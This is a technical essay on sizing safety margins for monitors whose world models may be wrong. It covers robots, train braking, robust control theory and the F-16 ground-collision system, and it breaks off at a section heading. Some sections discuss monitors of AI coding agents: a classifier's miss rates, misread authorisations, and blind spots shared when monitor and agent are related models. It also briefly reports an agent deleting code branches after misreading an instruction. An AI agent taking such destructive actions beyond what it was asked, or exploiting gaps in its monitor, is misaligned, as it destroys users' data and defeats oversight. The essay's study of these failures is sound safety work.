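# Safety margins for AI monitors whose own world models may be wrong

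## What a runtime monitor predicts and how its prediction can be wrong

A runtime monitor checks an AI agent's actions while the agent operates and can allow, block or escalate each one. The agent may be a robot driving across a warehouse or a language model running commands on a company's servers. In both cases, harm usually comes after the action, so the monitor has to predict it. The monitor's world model is whatever it uses to make predictions, from a one-line equation to a large language model. Model mismatch is the difference between what the world model predicts and what then happens. A safety margin is the extra distance, probability or time that the monitor requires because its prediction may be wrong.

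Trains have carried such monitors for years. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), an onboard computer calculates several times per second how far the train would travel if the emergency brakes came on now. When the remaining track gets too short, the computer overrides the driver, as the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains. Monitors for software agents are newer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks commands in place of the user of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says the need for monitoring grows with the stakes of an agent's actions, how hard they are to undo, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it. It lists deleting data as an irreversible action.

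### The parts of a monitor

Control engineers have a standard way to write a monitor down, which Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set out for robots. The state *x* holds everything needed to predict the system's behavior, such as position and speed. The agent proposes an action *u*. The world model *f* then gives the next state:

x(next) = f(x, u, d)

The last term, *d*, is a disturbance that stands for whatever the model does not predict, such as wind, a worn motor, or modeling error. A failure set represents harm by listing the states that the system must never reach.

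Checking that a system will stay out of the failure set for one more step is not enough, because failure may already be unavoidable, as when a drone is flying at a wall too fast to turn. Hsu and colleagues therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which some course of action avoids failure permanently. To judge whether an action keeps the system inside that set, a monitor has to predict several steps ahead (its horizon), including what will happen if it intervenes. The action that replaces a refused one is called the fallback, and a monitor combined with a fallback is called a safety filter.

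Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply these parts to agents built on language models. The action becomes a string of text, such as an instruction to click a button. The definition of harm becomes a number that measures the distance to failure. For a shopping agent, this number is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The monitor predicts the number and allows the action only if the prediction is above a threshold. Pandya and colleagues also point out that refusing to act is not a safe fallback for an agent steering a car toward an obstacle, since doing nothing causes the crash. Software can more often stop safely, though a half-finished database migration may be worse than one that was completed or never started.

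### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose an agent proposes a move that will leave a robot traveling at 2 m/s with an obstacle 1.2 m ahead. The monitor checks whether the robot could then stop before reaching the obstacle. Stopping distance is v²/(2a), where *v* is speed and *a* is the braking rate, and the world model assumes a braking rate of 2 m/s². The predicted stopping distance is 4/4 = 1.0 m, which is less than 1.2 m, so the monitor approves the move.

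The floor is wet, and the real braking rate is 1.4 m/s². The robot needs 4/2.8 = 1.43 m to stop. Even if it brakes as soon as the move ends, it reaches the obstacle at 0.8 m/s.

With a margin of 0.5 m, the monitor requires 1.5 m of clear floor. It blocks the move, so the robot brakes earlier, while it still has room. On a dry floor, any move that leaves between 1.0 and 1.5 m is harmless, but the monitor still blocks it.

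A harmful action that the monitor allows is a miss. A harmless action that it refuses is a false alarm, and conservatism is the share of harmless actions refused as the price of a margin. For this robot both rates follow from simple arithmetic, on the assumption that proposed moves leave anywhere from 1 to 3 m of clear floor, all distances equally likely:

| Margin | Harmless moves refused on a dry floor | Harmful moves approved on a wet floor |
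|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 m | 13% | 42% |
| 0.5 m | 25% | 0% |
| 1.0 m | 50% | 0% |

Past 0.43 m, extra margin buys nothing against this particular floor and goes on costing harmless moves. The figure also holds for one speed only. At 3 m/s the model predicts 2.25 m and the wet floor demands 3.21 m, so a half-meter margin is about half of what the robot needs. Putting the margin on the braking rate avoids this: a monitor that assumes 1.33 m/s² demands the same 1.5 m at 2 m/s and stays safe on the wet floor at any speed. (How to choose such numbers when nobody has measured the floor is the business of robust control.)

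ETCS also builds its margin into the assumed braking rate. It multiplies a train's nominal rate by one correction factor for the spread in performance on dry rails and by another for wet rails. In the European Railway Agency's example of a high-speed train, the two factors together reduce the assumed braking to a little over 70% of nominal, which is close to the reduction for the robot on a wet floor. Assuming weaker braking lengthens the distance ETCS supervises, so trains must run further apart and the line can carry fewer of them. The distance also grows when the computer has less specific data about the train. For one passenger train at 160 km/h, the distance from the first prompt to brake to the stopping point is 2,107 m if the computer has that train's own braking data and 2,464 m if it has to convert a generic rating.

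A model can also be too pessimistic. If the floor has better grip than the model assumes, the robot's monitor raises false alarms even without an added safety margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a study of robot safety filters, treats overconfidence as the more dangerous error, which seems right for a single action. Over thousands of actions, false alarms matter too, and designers of software monitors openly trade them off against missed dangers. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The first is fast and instructed to lean toward blocking. It stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of real traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 10,000 harmless actions, that means 40 interruptions instead of 850. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate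 could be quite different.

People also become less careful as they answer more interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted among routine permission prompts. They blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but only about 5% after clicking through 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a product to promote, and people may take less care in a mock environment than with their own code. Still, designers of a monitor that falls back on asking the user cannot assume that the user will stay attentive when false alarms are frequent.

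### What half a meter could mean for a deletion

Now take an agent that has orders to free up storage. It proposes to delete a volume, and the monitor approves because its records list a backup elsewhere. The backup does not exist and the data are gone. (Agents do make destructive mistakes: Anthropic's incident log includes remote code branches that an agent deleted after misreading an instruction.)

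The robot's margin worked because a predicted stopping distance can be wrong by a little. A backup either exists or doesn't, so the monitor needs something else in place of the half meter. There are several options, though none is quite equivalent. The monitor could require a probability of, say, 99% that the backup exists. Even if its probabilities are accurate, a thousand deletions approved right at that threshold would destroy the only copy of the data about ten times. It could require two backups, which helps if they don't fail together. It could also hold the volume for thirty days before erasing it. This delay seems closest to the half meter, because it also keeps a fallback available after the prediction has failed.

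Some harms in software do have a natural measure of distance. Pandya and colleagues gave their shopping agent a $50 budget, so a monitor could leave a margin by enforcing a limit of $45. For the volume, the easiest remedy is probably to check its actual state before acting. Anthropic's newer version of the classifier makes this kind of check for one family of commands. It receives the repository's current status before an action that could discard unsaved code.

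### Five kinds of error

The wet floor and the absent backup are different kinds of mistake, and a margin deals with them differently. Five kinds are worth separating.

| Error | Braking robot | Deleting the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The brakes give 1.4 m/s²; the model has 2 | A restore takes two days; the model has two hours |
| Missing mechanism | The model omits the delay before the brakes bite | Deleting the volume also deletes the backups stored with it |
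| Wrong belief about the present state | The robot is moving at 2.2 m/s; the sensor reads 2 | Last night's backup failed; the records list it as complete |
| Relevant fact left out of the representation | The camera does not register glass doors | The records have no field for who else uses the volume |
| Wrong definition of harm | Only collisions count; throwing the load off by braking hard does not | Only lost data count; the outage that follows does not |

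Safety margins work best when the monitor's model has the wrong parameter values. This kind of error is a number, so engineers can measure its spread and set the margin to cover the worst errors in that range.

A wrong belief about the present state is nearly as easy to handle when the state is a measured quantity. A robot moving 10% faster than its sensor reads needs 21% more room to stop, and ETCS allows for inaccurate speed readings in the same way. Hsu and colleagues describe the general method, in which the monitor keeps a set of possible states and approves an action only if it is safe from every one of them. The method is cruder for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a backup exists, because the monitor refuses every deletion as long as "no backup" remains in the set.

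A margin protects against a mechanism missing from the model only if the neglected effect fits inside the margin. Suppose the robot's brakes take 0.1 s to engage. That adds 0.2 m to its stopping distance, which becomes 1.63 m on the wet floor, so the robot crashes despite the 0.5 m margin. On dry rails, engineers can represent the spread in braking with a statistical model. Wet rails remain "extremely difficult to model", in the European Railway Agency's words, so the wet-rail factor comes from field tests. Actual braking can still be worse than such allowances assume. In October 2021 a train near Salisbury, in England, passed a red signal and struck the side of another at about 52 mph, according to the official investigation report, *Salisbury Tunnel Junction* (2023). The investigators' preliminary analysis, which RailUK reproduced, found that both the driver and the automatic protection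 system (an older British design, not ETCS) had demanded emergency braking. That command was correct, but the wheels slid, almost certainly because the rails offered too little grip, and the train did not stop in time.

Facts missing from the representation are even harder to handle. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested such a case with a robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C. One safety filter learned its world model from ordinary color images, which show temperature poorly, and another also had thermal images. Over 20 trials, the filter with thermal images always lifted the pan in time, while the color-only filter failed in 85% of them. An ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning, because a simple classifier reading the color model's internal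 encoding could tell overheated wax from safe wax 87% of the time. But most of the examples were safe, and the researchers estimated that the encoding removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for thermal images. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because a filter that can barely distinguish hot wax from cool wax would lift both sooner and become overcautious much faster than it reduced its misses.

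*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration, the adjustment of a model's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses the model represents. A margin computed from the model's own uncertainty cannot account for such a hazard either. A margin based on field experience at least reflects what happened, including effects that nobody modeled.

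A safety margin does almost nothing if the monitor's definition of harm is wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that a calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost function. A shopping monitor that counts only the cart total would let the agent meet a $50 budget by removing the one medicine the user needed, and lowering the limit to $45 would not prevent this. Sometimes a margin increases the harm, for example by making a robot brake hard more often and throw off more of its load.

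Some real failures fit more than one of these categories. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous effect, such as a deletion, but was wrong about whether the user's words authorized it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not obviously permit overwriting the project's history. More caution about what the command does would not have caught this error.

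### When the monitor shares the agent's model

Suppose the robot's route planner also assumes braking at 2 m/s². The planner proposes the move because it looks safe, and the monitor approves it for the same reason. If an agent proposes a harmful action once in 100 times and an independent monitor misses one harmful action in 100, a harmful action gets through once in 10,000 times. If the monitor misses exactly the cases the agent misjudged, the rate is one in 100.

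Search makes this problem worse because planners that optimize against a model tend to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably, as Wang and colleagues describe. A planner comparing fifty routes will often choose the one the model overrates most, so a margin sized for the model's average error is too small.

Language models raise the same worry, since many agents and monitors are language models trained on similar text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. The evidence is mixed on whether buying the monitor from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models judging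 other models' answers, which is closer to monitoring, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Given the later result, it is safer to assume that changing providers will not help.

Anthropic's classifier never receives the agent's own messages, so they cannot mislead it into accepting that a target is safe to delete. But it also doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier commands, so it cannot determine whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or invented it. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is related to the models it was checking, so any blind spots they share from training remain.

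Engineers of physical systems ask for more separation than that. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) counts a safety barrier as independent only if it works without relying on the agent's learned policy. Its examples are a mechanical interlock, a separately enforced speed limit and an independently evaluated safety filter. For the storage volume, the nearest equivalent is a test restore from the backup, because the result does not depend on what either model learned in training.

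## How robust control sizes a margin for a wrong model

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers that keep working when their model is somewhat wrong. It took shape in the late 1970s, after controllers that were optimal in theory had performed poorly in realistic tests. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes a design study in which a controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Engineers responded by stating in advance how wrong a model could be and checking the controller against every system within that range.

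### Feedback, gain and frequency

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference, usually many times a second. Suppose a robot must stay in position beside a shelf. When it is x meters off, the controller commands a speed of kx back toward the target, where k is the feedback gain. At k = 5 per second, an error of 10 cm produces a speed of 0.5 m/s. If measurements arrive instantly, the error shrinks smoothly toward zero, and faster with a larger k.

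Real measurements arrive late, so the robot keeps driving after it has reached the target and corrects the overshoot late as well. Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) simulates this kind of loop at k = 5. With a delay of 0.25 s, the system swings back and forth but settles, while with 0.33 s the loop is unstable and each swing is larger than the last.

Engineers study such loops with sine waves. If a system is linear, meaning that its response is proportional to its input, a sine wave input produces a sine wave output of the same frequency. The output may differ in height and lag behind the input. The ratio of output height to input height is the system's gain at that frequency, and the lag is its phase. Frequency, written ω, is in radians per second, and one full cycle is 2π radians. A pure delay has a gain of 1 at every frequency, but its phase lag grows with frequency. A delay of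 0.1 s is under 2% of a cycle at 1 rad/s and about a third of a cycle at 20 rad/s, so it harms fast corrections much more than slow ones.

### From one model to a set of models

Call the model G and the controller K. Robust control replaces the single model with a set:

true system = G × (1 + WΔ)

W bounds the model's relative error at each frequency. Δ is the unknown part, which can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1. If W is 0.2 at some frequency, the true response there may differ from the model's by up to 20%, in amplitude, phase or both. Engineers call this multiplicative uncertainty. W usually rises with frequency because models tend to be accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*.

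Schuster (2020), in *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*, shows how to obtain W in practice, using a system whose gain, response time and delay are uncertain, each between 2 and 3. The nominal model sets the gain and response time to 2.5 and omits the delay. Schuster computes the relative error at each frequency for 27 combinations of the three values, then fits a simple curve for W close to the largest errors.

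The remaining quantity is the closed-loop response, T = GK/(1 + GK), which describes how the output follows the target when the controller runs on the nominal model. T is close to 1 at frequencies where the feedback works well and falls toward 0 at frequencies too high for it.

The test for stability comes from the small-gain theorem. If two stable systems are connected in a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input, the loop is stable if the product of their gains is below 1 at every frequency. This is because a signal that is multiplied by g on each trip around the loop adds up to 1 + g + g² + … times its original size, and that sum is finite when g is a fraction below 1.

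To apply the theorem, separate Δ from everything else and follow a signal d that the model error adds to the model's output. Let v be the model's own output. The controller receives v + d and reacts to it, which gives v = −GK(v + d). Solving for v gives v = −Td. Before this signal reaches Δ again, W scales it. A signal that leaves Δ therefore comes back multiplied by −WT. The gain of Δ is at most 1, so the loop is stable for every system in the set if

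|W T| < 1 at every frequency.

*Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* derives the same condition geometrically. At each frequency, the response around the whole loop, GK, is a point in the complex plane, and the model error expands this point into a disc of radius |W GK|. Instability begins at −1, where a signal returns from the loop at full size and reinforces itself, so no disc may touch −1.

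The test can be written as |T| < 1/|W|, which gives a margin that depends on how wrong the model may be at each frequency. Where the model may be off by up to 20%, |T| can be anything below 5. Where it may be off by up to 200%, |T| has to stay below 0.5, so the controller must respond weakly at those frequencies.

NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, applies the test to a system whose model is accurate to 10% for slow signals and gets worse above 2 rad/s. A controller with a bandwidth of 6 rad/s passes easily. Its |WT| peaks at 0.3, so the error could be 3.3 times as large as assumed. A controller five times as fast fails with a peak of 1.42, even though it is stable on the nominal model and would tolerate 76° of extra lag, which most designers would consider generous. The lecture then constructs an error, 70% of the size W allows, that makes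 the loop oscillate at 199 rad/s. Such an error exists whenever |WT| exceeds 1, and engineers can put it into a detailed simulation to check whether it is realistic.

### A delay that the model leaves out

Suppose the robot at the shelf has measurements that are up to 0.1 s old. The model omits this delay and treats position as accumulated speed (an integrator). At frequency ω, the gain of GK is k/ω and the gain of T is k/√(ω² + k²). How large can k be?

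Leaving out a 0.1 s delay causes a relative error equal to the difference between a wave and the same wave arriving 0.1 s late, which has size 2|sin(0.05ω)| at frequency ω. This never exceeds 0.1ω, so W = 0.1ω is a safe and simple bound. |WT| then climbs toward 0.1k as the frequency rises, so the test is met for any k below 10 per second.

Using the exact error size allows k to rise to about 14.8. For delays of up to 0.1 s, the largest error is 2|sin(0.05ω)| up to about 31 rad/s and 2 at higher frequencies. With this error size, |WT| peaks near 20 rad/s.

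The true limit needs no error bound. An integrator always lags by a quarter of a cycle. The loop becomes unstable when the delay adds another quarter at the frequency where a wave comes back at full size, since each correction then pushes the wrong way. For this loop that frequency equals k, so the limit is 0.1k = π/2, or k ≈ 15.7. (At Frank's k = 5 the same formula puts the critical delay at 0.31 s, between the two that he simulated.)

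| Description of the error | Largest k allowed | Workable gains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0.1ω | 10 | 36% |
| W = exact error size | 14.8 | 6% |
| The delay itself | 15.7 | none |

The last column measures conservatism as before, but for workable gains instead of harmless actions. The first gap comes from a needlessly loose bound. At 100 rad/s, W = 0.1ω allows the model to be wrong by 1,000%, although a delay can make it wrong by at most 200%.

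The second gap remains even though the error size is exact, because W contains no information about phase. At k = 15, the set includes a system that amplifies waves at 20 rad/s by a third and delays them by a quarter of a cycle. That system would make the loop unstable, so the test rejects k = 15. But a delay never amplifies, and the robot would have been stable at k = 15.

"Fine" here means only that the swings eventually die out. At k = 15 the robot would swing past its target many times before settling, and it stops overshooting only below about k = 3.7. Neither bound would therefore constrain a designer who wants a smooth response. The exact formula is also easy to misapply. Textbooks give the largest tolerable delay as the phase margin (the extra lag that the loop can bear) divided by the frequency at which a wave returns at full size. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024)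 gives an example with three such frequencies, where the textbook formula yields a tolerable delay of 121 time units but the true figure is 0.43.

### Structured uncertainty

In other systems, conservatism reduces performance. Schuster starts with a controller gain of 1.13, from a standard tuning rule, which makes an "extreme" version of the system unstable. The gain has to come down to 0.31 to pass the test, although the extreme system would have stayed stable up to 0.58. Larsson, in slides on controllers for systems with delays, tuned a controller for a process whose delay was uncertain by 20%. Covering that uncertainty with a general bound on T left 15% more accumulated error than using a margin designed for delays, because a delay rotates the loop's response and a disc approximates a rotation poorly.

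One way to reduce this waste is structured uncertainty, in which the engineer also records where in the system each error can arise. In a machine with an uncertain motor and an uncertain sensor, for example, a signal from the sensor's error might reach the motor at ten times its size, while a signal from the motor's error might reach the sensor at one hundredth of its size. Together, the two paths multiply a signal by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the signal would sustain itself only if the error in each component had a gain of about 3.2.

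The plain small-gain test gives a tolerance of 0.1 for the same machine because it allows Δ to mix the two channels, so that the sensor's error responds directly to the motor's signal. A gain of only 0.1 is enough for such an error to destabilize the machine, which multiplies it by ten on the way back. If the sensor can't pick up the motor's signal, the plain test understates the tolerance by a factor of 32. But if it can, say through a shared power supply, the figure of 3.2 is dangerously high.

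In 1982, control theorists introduced a measure for this called the structured singular value, μ. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest error that fits the structure and makes the loop unstable, and it replaces the plain gain in the test. Wu, in *Robust Control*, shows that μ never exceeds the plain gain, so the structured test never rejects more than the plain one does. Because μ is hard to compute exactly in general, engineers usually rescale the signals to make the plain gain as small as possible, which gives an upper limit on μ. In the example, rescaling turns the 10 and the 0.01 into about 0.32 each, and the reciprocal is the tolerance of about 3.2. This limit is exact when there are only a few separate errors, but it can still be too cautious when there are more.

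Accounting for the structure of the error also guards against the opposite mistake of testing one part at a time. According to Safonov and Fan, engineers in the mid-1970s still designed multi-loop feedback systems one loop at a time and ignored what would happen if several gains changed together. NASA's lecture includes the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. The satellite is guaranteed to stay stable only while the combined error's gain is below 0.0995, or about 10%, and it is sensitive even when each error stays in its own channel.

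### Optimal for the model

One well-known kind of controller that is optimal for its model also has some tolerance for model error built in. If a controller minimizes a quadratic cost on a linear model and can measure the entire state, it stays stable as long as the true gain is at least half the modeled gain, no matter how large the true gain is. Safonov and Fan date the proof to 1975.

Most controllers cannot measure the system's full state, so the standard approach is to add a Kalman filter, which runs the model alongside the real system and continually corrects its estimate of the state from noisy measurements. The combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and it is optimal for its model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

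Doyle's counterexample is a small unstable system with one input and one measurement. The true input gain is m times the value in the model, and the filter uses the model's value. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight that the designer puts on errors in the state, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances that the filter assumes. With both at 1, the true gain can be at most 5.6% above the model's. With both at 1,000, the limit is 0.09%, and larger settings bring it arbitrarily close to zero. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) worked through a version with sampled measurements and settings of 1,000. That loop is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value. Doyle noted that designers often raised q or σ in the hope of making a controller less sensitive.

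The weakness comes from the model inside the controller. The filter uses an assumed gain to predict the effect of every command, so if that gain is wrong, the controller acts on a wrong estimate. A runtime monitor that infers the present state with the same model it uses for prediction is open to the same kind of error.

A controller that relies less on the model can tolerate much larger gain errors on Doyle's system. A note titled *doyle counterexample* compares the LQG controller with a simple PID controller, the standard type in industry. The PID controller stays stable at any gain above a third of nominal, while the LQG controller, with q and σ at 1, is stable only from 0.92 to 1.06 times nominal. But the PID controller tolerates less delay, about 0.08 s against 0.13 s, so a large margin against one kind of error is no evidence of a margin against another. Mirkin gives a more extreme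 example, a controller that uses a model of the system's delay to cancel it. As its gain rises, this controller can still withstand a doubling of the loop gain or 60° of extra lag, but the delay error it can tolerate shrinks to zero.

Engineers still run into Doyle's result. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) computed LQG controllers for the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Every computed controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had poor phase margins. Adding a |WT|-type bound to the optimization improved the margins.

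Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on how much worse than optimal a controller will be when an algorithm learns it from a given amount of recorded data. The limit holds for any algorithm that produces a linear controller. They applied it to classic fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's system, and found cases where learning a good controller takes a great deal of data.

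### Margins on predicted states

The tests so far establish whether a loop settles down. A monitor usually has to check instead whether a predicted path stays out of the failure set, which requires a margin in the units of the state, such as meters from a wall.

Let e be the distance between the predicted and the actual state. At each step the existing error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L, and model mismatch adds at most w:

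e(next) ≤ L·e + w

If the prediction starts from an accurate measurement, the error after n steps is at most w(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which equals w(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1. The monitor then requires the predicted position n steps ahead to be at least that far from the wall. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. For w = 0.05 m the margins are:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
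|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 10 | 0.33 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| 20 | 0.44 m | 1.00 m | 2.86 m |
| 30 | 0.48 m | 1.50 m | 8.22 m |
| Eventually | 0.50 m | no limit | no limit |

All three columns start with the same 5 cm. In a corridor 4 m wide, the margins from the two walls meet in the middle at the 17th step for a robot with L = 1.1, so no predicted position is permissible from that step on. The monitor would reject every plan of that length. A shorter horizon avoids this, but it may end before the robot has time to stop.

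In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a slower controller and treated the difference between the two as a bounded disturbance. One of their examples is a simulated drone that moves up and down, with L = 1.05 and a horizon of 30 steps. At the end of the horizon, the margin cuts the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%. They chose 30 steps as a compromise, because a longer horizon looks further ahead but narrows these ranges more. The drone never broke a constraint in 100 simulated flights. The largest imitation error was 1.35, less than half of the 3 that the margin allowed for.

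The growth in the table assumes that nobody corrects the error along the way. Tube-based predictive control drops that assumption. The planner chooses a nominal path, and a second, simpler controller pushes the real system back toward the path whenever it drifts. If z is the nominal state, x the real one and v the planned input, the system receives v + K(x − z), where K is now the gain of this corrective feedback. For a linear model with matrices A and B, the error then follows

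e(next) = (A + BK)e + w

The real system stays within a band around the nominal path, called the tube, and the planner only has to keep the whole tube clear of the failure set. For a single state with A = 1.1 and B = 1, a gain of K = −0.2 reduces the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.9, so the margin that reached 2.86 m after 20 steps never exceeds 0.5 m.

The corrections use part of the system's control authority. At an error of 0.5 m this feedback needs an input of 0.1, and the planner has to reserve that much at every step. A stronger K would shrink the tube further, up to a point, but strong feedback also makes an ignored delay dangerous.

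Published versions differ mainly in how the tube changes along the path. According to *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021), the two most widely used methods are to let the tube widen from step to step, as in the L = 0.9 column, and to give it its final width from the start. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a widening tube for a two-wheeled robot that balances like an upside-down pendulum. This suits the robot because, without feedback, it falls over and its prediction errors grow quickly. Some widening comes from the method rather than the system. Earlier controllers that updated their model while running also had to allow for updates they had not made yet, so their error bounds widened with the horizon. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026)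 removes this extra widening by holding the model fixed within each prediction.

Feedback does not automatically bring L below 1. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that, for a system like their drone, someone would have to prove that the corrected error shrinks. The corrective controller also has to be running. If an agent sends a fixed sequence of commands and checks nothing until the end, the monitor has to use the uncorrected L, which makes the margin larger.

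### The bound on the mismatch

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the error is no larger than a stated bound. Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*, makes this condition explicit by requiring a set of models that is guaranteed to contain the real system. That guarantee can't be derived from the mathematics, so someone has to measure or argue for W, w and L. The measurements are often poorest where the margin depends on them most. Frazzoli notes that accurate measurements are very hard to get at high frequencies, and that a system that is unstable without feedback is very hard to test.

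Even a certificate can rest on estimates. The network of Alsmeier and colleagues satisfies its error bound only if neither it nor the original controller changes too steeply between data points. They estimated both rates of change numerically for the drone, then rounded one up from 19.9 to 20 and, "for caution", raised the other from 21.4 to 25. This was sensible engineering, but it added a second margin to the first, and they chose its size by judgment.

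Some errors fall outside the set however large W is. Multiplicative uncertainty assumes that the model already includes every instability in the real system, as Dahleh and colleagues point out, so a model that omits one has no valid W. An engineer can also estimate the bound from data, even while the system is running, as in *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023). A smaller estimate gives a narrower tube. The guarantee then depends on whether past data represent future conditions.

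At k = 9, the robot at the shelf passes even the crudest of the three tests, which allowed any k below 10. But if the bound is wrong and the delay is really 0.2 s, the loop is stable only below k = 7.9, and the robot swings wider and wider until it hits the shelf.

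## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such crashes with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, in which 24 people died. Since 2014 the Air Force has been fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when a crash is about to become unavoidable, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS is a safety filter, and the agent it overrides is a human pilot. Its margin, like every margin in robust control, depends on a bound on the model's error, and engineers could measure much of that error in flight.

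### One cycle

The world model covers where the aircraft is, where the ground is, and what the aircraft will do if the autopilot starts a recovery now. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the software combines these three things.

The system gets the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation, and terrain heights from a digital grid map that the pilot loads before takeoff. The software selects an area of this map ahead of the aircraft. The area is a fan in straight flight, and the fan leans into any turn. In a steep dive the area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software then cuts the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip, which gives a two-dimensional profile. This step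 is already cautious, because it treats a peak off to one side as if it stood directly ahead.

Next the software predicts the recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) divides the prediction into the delay before the maneuver, the maneuver itself and the climb afterwards. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

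Finally, the software compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain profile. As long as the path clears the terrain by the required buffer, the pilot keeps control and the cycle repeats. When it no longer does, the autopilot flies the recovery. Just before the autopilot takes over, converging chevrons appear on the pilot's display and an audible warning sounds. The pilot can cancel the maneuver or pull harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled harder, reaching 7 g.

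The software predicts only its own fallback, a standard maneuver that an autopilot flies and that engineers can test in advance. It does not need to infer the pilot's intentions. As long as the fallback maneuver would still work, the pilot can safely do almost anything for another fraction of a second.

### What the buffer has to cover

According to Skoog, the flight tests had to measure how much the navigation solution, the terrain data and the autopilot's precision contributed to the "error budget".

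The size of the production system's altitude buffer does not seem to be public. Fabara reports that engineers adjusted the altitude buffers after 2010, among other changes meant to widen protection and reduce unnecessary takeovers. In a 1998 prototype, the pilot chose the minimum altitude. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by a journalist who flew in the back seat, gives settings from 50 ft for fast low-level flight to 6,000 ft for a simulated blackout.

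A simplified calculation shows how engineers could size such a buffer. Suppose an F-16 is diving toward flat ground at 250 m/s (about 490 knots) with its wings level. At constant speed, a pull-up at n times gravity from a dive angle γ uses up a height of

h = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where *v* is speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. Now suppose that the ground is 10 m higher than the map shows, the aircraft responds 0.1 s late, and the pull reaches 4.5 g instead of 5. (These errors are illustrative, not measurements from the F-16.)

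| Dive angle | Height used by a 5 g pull | Extra height for the errors | Same margin as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 18 m | 0.41 s |
| 30° | 210 m | 52 m | 0.42 s |
| 60° | 750 m | 132 m | 0.61 s |

The last column divides the extra height by the rate of descent. From the shallowest dive to the steepest, the margin in meters grows more than sevenfold, while the margin in seconds grows by about half. According to Skoog's slides, "Time is a Better Metric than Distance" because it evens out differences in speed and dive angle. The test team therefore measured available reaction time, which is how much later a recovery could start and still succeed. A fixed buffer of 52 m would start the recovery 1.2 s early in the 10° dive but only 0.24 s early in the 60° dive, well short of the 0.61 s that the errors require.

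Adding the errors together assumes that they all occur at once. If they are independent, engineers can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 33 m for the 30° dive. This smaller buffer does not cover the case where all the errors occur together.

### Why avoiding false alarms ranks above rescue

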